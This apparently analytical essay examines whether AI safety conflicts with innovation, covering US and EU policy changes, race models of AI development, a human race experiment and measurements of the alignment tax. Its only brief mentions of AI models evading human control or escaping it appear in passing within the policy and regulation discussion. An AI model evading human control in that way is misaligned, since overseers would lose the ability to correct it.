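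Kraus's other examples make it less likely that the statement was an exception. In 2025, for instance, NATO published a summary of its plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, in which it called some acquisition and procedural risks "an inherent part of innovation and rapid adoption". NATO made the trade-off explicit and chose speed. However, these are largely the risks of buying equipment that turns out badly, and an army may reasonably accept more of them during a war in Europe.

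### Two American presidents

The sharpest reversal took place in the United States. Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. He wrote in its opening section that realising the benefits of AI "requires mitigating its substantial risks". He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers tell the government when they trained models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests. The order also sought to promote innovation by attracting foreign AI experts and giving academic researchers access to computing power.

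Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which describes existing policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and makes "global AI dominance" the national aim. Biden had presented much the same policies as a way to get AI's benefits by reducing its risks. Neither order contains an estimate of how much risk or innovation was at stake. The reporting duty in Biden's order gave officials no power to block a model, so it was probably a small barrier, although companies could reasonably expect stricter rules to follow.

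Executive Order 14179 also called for an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. One section has the title "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", and its authors wrote that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", as Kraus reports. They recommended deleting misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's framework for managing AI risk. (In December 2025 Trump took the campaign to state laws with Executive Order 14365.)

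But the plan kept much of what the AI safety community wants. It proposed research into how models work internally and how people can control them, and called for the government to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. It even put the research on control in its chapter on accelerating innovation. The administration evidently objected much less to making AI systems controllable than to regulation and certain social aims.

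### Both aims in one European law

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives both aims in its first article: a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. A whole chapter is titled "Measures in support of innovation". Its main instrument is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of a new system. (This has nothing to do with the sandbox that contains an AI model during a test.)

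Suppose a start-up is building software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The company agrees a plan with a national authority, then trains and tests the software for a limited time under the authority's guidance. If it follows the plan and guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act during the trial, though the company must still compensate anyone it harms. The authority can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. At the end, the company receives a report it can use as evidence that the software complies with the law. Small companies have priority and generally take part for free.

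These measures mostly lower costs that the Act creates. By adopting them, lawmakers conceded part of the regulatory claim, namely that the rules impose costs on start-ups. They also exempted systems built solely for scientific research.

Some European governments had wanted larger concessions. France proposed in 2022 that the Act should cover general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation instead. In between, the French start-up Mistral raised 105 million euros. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Kraus uses this episode to show that Trump's return cannot explain the whole European shift, which seems right, because France changed its position a year before the American election. The episode also suggests that a government's view of the trade-off can depend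 on whether it has a company to protect.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a simplification package, the digital omnibus, that would postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply with them were late, and the Commission wanted to wait until the standards were ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on fixed dates instead. The rules would apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

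Some parts of the package do not favour innovation. The negotiators added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, and gave governments more time to set up sandboxes, which delays help for start-ups too. The strongest argument for postponement is that companies can't easily comply with unfinished standards. Kraus similarly argues that governments can fit international rules to more advanced systems if they wait. But waiting leaves job applicants and borrowers without the Act's protection for another 16 months.

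### New names for the safety institutes

In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their testing institutes. On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and child sexual abuse images, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

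Both statements can be true only if the institute had been doing little on bias. In 2023 the government had promised that it would study bias and misinformation. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned".

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other parts of his department would deal with bias, and that Britain could not seize the opportunities of AI "unless we mitigate its potential risks". He also cited a warning that risks may come "from the models themselves", the central worry of the AI safety community, as well as from people who misuse them. The institute thus gave up work on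 bias, a subject that matters most to the AI ethics community, but kept most of what matters to the safety community, although its name is not associated with either group.

On 3 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute had no power to limit anyone, because developers cooperated with it voluntarily. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements, according to the department's list of its tasks, which include evaluating "demonstrable risks, such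 as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

Observers disagreed about what the new name meant. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a change in priorities from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a different name.

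The centre's later conduct mostly supports MacKenzie. In May 2026 CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as its parent agency, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre therefore had testing agreements with five leading developers, up from two when its name referred to safety rather than innovation. Axios also mentioned reports that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release, which would go well beyond Biden's reporting duty.

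Governments can therefore change how they talk about safety without changing what they do. Strong language also does not guarantee action, and the language at Bletchley did not oblige anyone to test anything. Names and declarations show what officials wanted an audience to hear. Judging whether safety work has grown or shrunk would require looking at budgets, staff, the depth of the tests and what happens when a model fails one. The number of CAISI's agreements does not show how deep the tests are or what happens after a failure.

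### Whether "safety" had already narrowed the debate

Some advocates of responsible AI distrusted the word "safety" well before governments dropped it. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, took up their concern in a speech on 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened. She wanted leaders to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. She suggested that the threat is "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs.

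Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes the remark as a challenge to the summit's focus on extinction and technical fixes. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that different groups can share loosely without agreeing on a definition. For example, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination as a safety problem, so a hiring tool that rejects women could be unsafe under it. The same tool might not be unsafe under a 2024 California bill, which dealt mainly with mass casualties and huge financial losses.

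In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, an essay for the website Tech Policy Press, Chen (2023) objects that even Harris's broad definition of safety limits the remedies. If every harm is a safety problem, the natural response is to audit systems, set standards and require reports. An audit can establish whether software that monitors warehouse workers is accurate and treats them equally, but it does not address whether the employer should be monitoring them so closely or who gains from the data.

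Chen supports this with a history by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s the Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from lawless violence. Murakawa argues that by defining the problem as lawlessness, officials directed reform towards more professional policing and made it harder to challenge violence that followed the rules. The comparison shows how a word can narrow a policy, but it does not show that "safety" narrowed AI policy. Executive Order 14110, issued the same week as Harris's speech, covered housing, work and education as well as frontier models. However, its main new duty for private companies was the reporting rule for very large models, which fits Chen's expectation fairly well.

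Senator Ted Cruz feared almost the opposite of what Chen did, that the word "safety" would be used to promote social justice covertly rather than crowd it out. Kraus reports that in April 2025 Cruz accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called Biden-era censorship around race and gender. Both fears depend on how much the word covered. Its broad meaning helped Biden and Harris hold a coalition together, but it also gave anyone who disliked one part of the agenda a reason to distrust the rest. Kraus suspects that this is why the Trump administration became wary of discussing AI risk at all. The British change of name went some way towards separating these parts, to the disadvantage of people who worried about bias.

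### The "false choice" that everyone rejects

Harris also said in 2023 that she and Biden rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the investment firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, now uses the same phrase. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm complains that debates in Washington "pit innovation against safety" and argues that the United States needs both. Andreessen's manifesto, by contrast, lists "trust and safety" among its enemies. The firm adds that its funds run for 10 to 20 years, so it loses money if unsafe products ruin the market. This gives it a real incentive to prevent harm, but only harm that also affects its investors.

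The firm a16z still sees a trade-off between safety and innovation in rules on building models, but not in rules on using them. Its *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* warns against "restrictions that slow AI innovation" and calls on governments to punish harmful conduct instead. This approach is useful for fraud or discrimination, where a court can act after the event, but it gives little protection against a model that causes irreversible harm, or one that escapes control before anyone has chosen to use it.

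a16z does propose that a federal office should measure dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human control. But it also argues that AI adds no net risk in cybersecurity, because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. That doesn't follow. If both sides can find software flaws faster, a hospital that takes a month to install repairs is worse off than before.

Wiaterek and colleagues also reject the "dichotomy", and Jason Crawford called it a false one, so it is hard to infer a speaker's policy from the phrase. The proposals differ much more than the slogans. Wiaterek and colleagues want developing countries to build their own capacity for safety work and help write international rules. Crawford wants engineers to solve the safety problems without a pause. Under Biden's order, the developer of a very large model had to tell the government about the training and hand over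 its safety test results. Under the a16z plan, the developer would publish a label, like the nutrition facts on food, listing details such as who built the model, when it came out and which languages it supports. The suggested label does not include any safety test results.

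## Race models and an experiment on cutting safety for speed

The claim that a cautious developer or country loses to its competitors is about incentives, so theorists can examine it with race models, without data from any laboratory.

### One race, one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

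Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A larger µ makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking. If µ is 0.5, a team that abandons all its precautions gains a full point, which is twice the largest possible gap in capability. If µ is 3, that point cannot make up for a large gap.

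Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. (They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build.) A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival with the same safety level, s, is worth s times the enmity, e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But if the team wins anyway, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

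s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if µ is at least e × n. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams and an enmity of 1, a µ of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75% chance of disaster. If µ rises to 1.5, safety rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams under different assumptions about what they know.

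| Each team knows | Enmity 1, µ = 0.5 | Enmity 1, µ = 1.5 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 83% | 50% | 78% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 83% | 52% | 67% | 30% |

In every column, teams are safest when they know no team's capability, not even their own. When two teams with an enmity of 1 know only their own capability, each sets its safety at half that capability. The strongest possible team, with capability µ, then chooses µ/2, which is what every team would have chosen without that knowledge, and all weaker teams choose less. Strong teams use part of their advantage to be safer, but they don't go above µ/2 because added safety bunches the scores together, so a small cut in safety overtakes more rivals and becomes more tempting.

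When the teams know everyone's capability, the danger depends on how close the race is. A runner-up with an enmity of 1 would rather win with almost no precautions than lose, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead in capability. If the capabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the runner-up's capability is 0.05, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.35.

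This result suggests a drawback of the shared capability measures that laboratory leaders proposed in November 2026, because published scores show rivals how close they are. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and an agreed limit is hard to enforce without such scores. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

Enmity is probably the part of the model that people can change most easily. Halving it removes the risk when µ is 1.5 and nobody knows anyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it through joint projects, shared discoveries and mergers, and mergers also reduce the number of teams. Five teams that know nobody's capability and have an enmity of 1 face a 90% chance of disaster when µ is 0.5 and 70% when it is 1.5. But a campaign that portrays China's success in AI as a national catastrophe raises enmity if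 laboratories and officials believe it.

### When regulation helps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model the race over many rounds and ask when a regulator should intervene. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and advances one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances further (1.5 steps in the main example). Developers earn some income every round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Unsafe developers risk a setback that wipes out their earnings, and they lose a round's income whenever a monitor catches them. Over time, developers in a simulated population tend to copy the strategies that earn most.

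In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two developers who make the same choice about safety share the prize, but an unsafe pair finishes 1.5 times as fast as a safe pair and so earns 1.5 times as much per round if no setback occurs. Safety is better for both only if the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%. But an unsafe developer who faces a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads unless the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%.

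Between 33% and 78%, all developers would do better if everyone were safe, but competition drives them to be unsafe, so regulation makes them better off. Above 78%, they choose safety without being told to. Below 33%, a rule that enforces safety does more harm by slowing progress than good by preventing setbacks. With more than two developers, regulation also helps at some levels above 78%, because there is a greater chance that at least one developer is unsafe and wins.

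In a long race, safe behaviour can spread even when unsafe behaviour would produce more welfare. In Han and colleagues' example, an unsafe developer has a 50% chance of being caught and a 10% risk of a setback. Two unsafe developers then earn about 1.35 each per round, compared with 1 each for two safe ones. Safe behaviour still spreads because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever its unsafe rival is caught. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would raise welfare in such cases. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the 2023 pause letter, helped fund the work, so this conclusion is unlikely to have been tailored to the sponsor.

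But "welfare" here means the developers' average payoff. Even when Han and colleagues let a setback hurt others, they divide the damage among the competitors. A chatbot that helped someone build a weapon would harm many people who had no share in the prize. Counting that harm would lower the risk at which regulation becomes worthwhile, so the 33% threshold is not a level of danger the public should accept.

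The practical advice is also hard to follow. In an article for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) urged regulators to estimate how long each race will last and wrote that the races due to end soonest will be the most important to regulate. A regulator would need to know when the race will end, how risky the shortcuts are and how much they speed up development, and people who disagree about AI policy usually disagree about all three.

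The abstract of the journal version of *To Regulate or Not* makes the point that belief in a race can make it real, even if there was none to begin with. Developers who expect rivals to cut corners have a reason to do so first.

### How much risk growth is worth

Even a society without rivals would have to decide how much danger to accept for AI's benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, considers this choice with a single planner who decides for everyone. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use, and that each year also carries a 1% chance of human extinction.

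The planner should keep using AI as long as another year's growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000, judging by what people pay to reduce their risk of death. Consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

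How long the planner uses AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner uses AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out along the way. Under a common alternative, in which extra consumption loses its value faster, the planner stops after four and a half years. People are then 57% richer, and the total risk of extinction is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never uses AI in either case.

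The answer changes again if AI also saves lives. In an extended version of the model, the planner faces a single risk of extinction at the moment of adoption. On the more cautious view of consumption, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. Infinite consumption would raise this only to 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a life. But if 10% growth came with halved death rates, the planner would accept up to 29%. Longer lives and extinction are both measured in years of life, so the gains from longer lives do not fade as people get richer. Cures for disease are therefore a much better argument for taking risks with AI than wealth is.

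In the scenario with infinite consumption, putting more weight on future generations lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. That result comes from adding up wellbeing across everyone who will ever live, and it is a reason to be wary of the method as well as an argument for AI. Jones also points out that the planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would think the risk of extinction is much worse, because extinction also prevents every later generation.

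In this model the planner can reduce the risk only by using less AI. Jones notes that spending on safety might also reduce it, and that waiting for this could be worthwhile. An extension posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, lets the planner pause, and corrected calculations from August 2025 show that pausing is best for some parameter values. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) treats safety as something society buys with part of its income, rather than as growth it gives up. It concludes that in most of the scenarios considered, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even without counting future generations.

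Unlike a planner, who weighs the danger to everyone, the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* weigh the benefit of beating each other. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 0.5, they run at least a 75% risk of disaster, compared with the 29% that Jones's planner accepts even when AI halves death rates. Both models use illustrative figures, but they show how competition could lead developers to take risks that even a strong supporter of growth would reject.

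### A race with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) used an online game to test whether people behave like the competitors in these models. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research volunteers. Of these, 340 finished the game, and the main analysis covers 338.

Each player represented a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choices, earnings and progress. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance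 of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

A winner could still lose all earnings from the race to a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, with a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Players who tied for first faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

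Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main prediction, that players would choose Safe more often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%. But players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They had also predicted that a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would affect how often the player chose Unsafe, but they found no such effect.

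The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10% afterwards, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests that people respond to risk when the difference in risk is large enough. However, 69% of the players in this group were South African, compared with 23% in the group with a maximum risk of 60%. In regressions that account for the players' backgrounds and the pairing, the difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe is not statistically significant.

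Fernández Domingos and Han calculated that two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. Players in the riskier groups still chose Unsafe more than half the time. That fits the competitive claim, but 56% is also close to what random choices would produce, and the theoretical model that best fits the data includes a lot of random behaviour.

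In a ten-round race, a player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe nine times finishes half a step ahead of an opponent who always chooses Safe. With a maximum risk of 60%, that player has only a 6% chance of a setback. This is why always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium among the strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare. When the maximum risk is 90%, the equilibrium strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's previous choice.

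After the preregistered tests failed, they explored what else might explain the choices. The best predictor was the opponent's previous move. The odds that a player chose Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just chosen it. But in the regression they had planned, which gives each pair its own baseline, this effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance, so some of the apparent retaliation may come from pairs settling into habits. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

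The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker still. Being ahead reduced Unsafe choices only after both players had chosen Safe, and the result was statistically significant in one of the four main regressions that included race position (p = 0.048). The rules also provide a simpler explanation than fear. Only winners suffer setbacks, so a player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe for the extra points without danger. A real laboratory could cause an accident even if it were in second place.

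The experiment had no group that played without a rival, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, so it cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices. The unsafe option paid better in every round whatever the opponent did, so some people might have chosen it just as often when playing alone.

### Whether deregulation buys a lead

In all three races, whoever finishes first gets a prize that rivals cannot take back. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, doubts that nations competing over AI are in such a race. He criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that extra speed does more for national security than the safety that oversight would provide. Countries that hold this belief plan to write the rules after they have won.

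That plan makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if reaching the frontier first makes a country safer despite the new dangers. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, and his evidence on lasting leads is the most relevant to the competitive claim. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

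Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear because the technology spreads easily. Each level of performance quickly becomes cheaper to reach, many developers publish their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers. American restrictions on chip exports also pushed Chinese companies to get more out of limited computing power. If a lead lasts only months, he argues, a country that gives up oversight to gain one accepts permanent risks for a temporary advantage. And if every country reasons this way, all of them lose their safeguards and none stays ahead, much like the developers in the middle range of Han and colleagues' short race.

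The data have weaknesses. They end in February 2025, almost two years ago. Scores on MMLU were nearing the maximum, which makes strong models hard to tell apart, and Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not which model is better at hacking or research. Still, David Sacks's June 2026 estimate that America leads by six to nine months fits Abiri's view that leads are short.

The best reply is that a short lead could still be decisive. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence. If AI systems also speed up AI research, a country six months ahead might use them to extend its lead. Supporters of a race can add that computing capacity is harder to copy than ideas, that chip controls may take years to have their full effect, and that customers who build their businesses around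 one company's models are slow to switch. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, whom Abiri cites for the opposing view, argue that the United States can and should keep its lead in this way.

Both sides tend to overlook a further consequence of AI's rapid spread. If countries catch up quickly, a careful country that falls a few months behind doesn't lose much, which weakens the argument for deregulation. But its domestic rules also protect it less, because dangerous capabilities will soon be available from abroad. That weakens the argument for acting alone and makes international rules more valuable.

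### Which assumptions produce the trade-off

In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety conflicts with speed because a team's score is defined as its capability minus its safety. If precautions did not lower the score, every team would choose complete safety, however much it hated its rivals. Han and colleagues assume that unsafe developers move faster. If they were no faster, the 33% threshold would fall to zero, and shared safety would be the better outcome whenever there was any risk of a setback. Participants in the experiment read in their instructions that Unsafe development was faster, so their choices are not evidence that it is. In Jones's model, the same decision determines both growth and the risk of extinction.

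The gap between the rewards for winning and losing matters almost as much. Competitors sacrifice the most safety when the winner takes nearly everything and a rival's success is worthless to them. The pressure would be weaker in a market where the company with the second-best model still earns a good income. Customers might also leave a company after an accident, in which case some precautions would improve its position in the race.

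These models also leave out many of the pressures on a real laboratory. Staff can resign over safety, courts can award damages, and governments can threaten new rules. The simple models do not explain well why OpenAI interrupted its own training in 2026, although its leaders said this weakened its competitive position. The interruption suggests that laboratories have more options than Safe and Unsafe, though one case doesn't show that careful companies can survive in the market. Boards, managers and research teams also take part in a laboratory's decisions, whereas each player in the experiment had two minutes to decide and a prize of £2.

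Applying the theory to a particular company would require estimates of its main quantities. Estimating µ, for example, would mean comparing how much ground a laboratory gains by skipping a month of tests with how much it gains from better researchers or more chips. Armstrong and colleagues do not estimate µ for any real developer, and Han and colleagues chose their speed advantage of 1.5 as an illustration.

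## Whether making AI models safer makes them less capable

To test part of the race models' assumption that safety slows development, researchers compare an AI model's abilities before and after safety training. Any loss of ability is the alignment tax. Papers about training models to refuse harmful requests often call it the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as

tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ), or zero if J(θ) is at least as high as J(θ₀)

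where J is the model's score on reasoning tests, θ₀ stands for its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) before safety training, and θ for its parameters afterwards.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports how safety training affected a model that had averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science. After training on one set of 1,000 safety examples, the model averaged 56.3%, a drop of 7.1 percentage points. When trained instead on a different set of 1,000, it averaged 32.5%, a drop of 30.9 points. The loss of capability therefore depends on the training method as well as the model, and no single figure can represent it for safety training in general.

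Some definitions of the safety tax assume that safety training makes models less capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, says such training will "inevitably sacrifice" general performance. Whether it does should be determined by measurement, and the formula in *SAVeR²* sensibly allows the tax to be zero.

### Early results

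In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described having people compare a model's answers, then training the model by rewarding the kind they preferred. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than the original GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers then mixed in some of GPT-3's original training on ordinary text, which removed most but not all of the losses.

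The same training made the model much more useful to the people giving it instructions, who preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. But Ouyang and colleagues trained mostly for helpfulness, so their result is better evidence about alignment in the broad sense than about refusing dangerous requests.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to be both helpful and harmless, and found that the effect on capability depended on model size. Small models did worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on questions asked without worked examples and did about as well as before when examples were included.

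OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams as 73.7% before training with human feedback and 74.0% afterwards. But the training damaged the model's calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. A test that counts only correct answers doesn't measure calibration.

Researchers have also looked for ways to restore capabilities lost in the training. The 2025 survey describes work by Lin and colleagues, who found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the parameters from before and after the training, but a slight loss remained.

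### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, renewed discussion of whether making models safer makes them less capable. Huang and colleagues studied three such models, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). To measure harmfulness, they asked the models 1,000 harmful questions and had another AI model judge the answers.

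They compared two sets of safety examples. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with the same short reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. SafeChain uses long reasoning that explains why the request is a problem. The table gives their results for the model s1.1, in per cent.

| Stage of training | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
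| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before it learned to reason. The model probably learned to stop thinking. It went through 1,000 examples of one-sentence reasoning five times, with no ordinary problems mixed in to show that it should still reason at length on other tasks. The training took ten minutes on eight chips. This is a crude way to make a model safe, so the result is a poor guide to how much reasoning ability a model would lose if a careful developer trained it.

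The SafeChain result probably reflects a real loss, since scores fell on all three tests, but the size of that loss is uncertain. One of the tests, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% means that the model solved nine instead of twelve. Because the average gives each test equal weight, those three problems account for almost half of the average loss of 7.1 points.

On the other two models, Huang and colleagues measured reasoning with GPQA alone. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score by one point, or two questions out of 198, while harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. It lowered the third model, LIMO, by eight points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues treat all these results as a trade-off between reasoning and safety, but LIMO's reasoning got worse with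 no gain in safety, which can happen when bad training damages a model.

The table also shows that reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%, so a developer who makes a model more capable without further safety work may undo earlier safety training. Even after SafeChain, the model gave harmful answers almost twice as often as it had before the reasoning training, though it reasoned much better.

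Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for the corresponding stage of its R1 model. Their findings also conflict with the SafeChain paper, which had reported that SafeChain improved reasoning on some tests.

### Attempts to remove the tax

Later researchers have mostly accepted that the tax exists and tried to shrink it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another study that found a trade-off between safety and capability when developers continue training a model. It also cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning offer a better balance. DirectRefusal, whose examples contain very little reasoning, shows that shortening the reasoning helps only up to a point.

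One promising idea, which began as a guess by Huang and colleagues, is that safety training harms a model's reasoning less when the examples resemble the model's own writing. SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model they tested lost the least reasoning ability. A model trained on another model's writing has to learn that model's style as well as what to refuse, and the change of style may disrupt its reasoning.

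*ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusing harmful requests, collects the reasoning and refusals it produces, and then trains the model on them, so no larger model has to supply the answers. The paper reports favourable trade-offs between safety and reasoning on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Another method, RPSA, freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the model is trained for safety.

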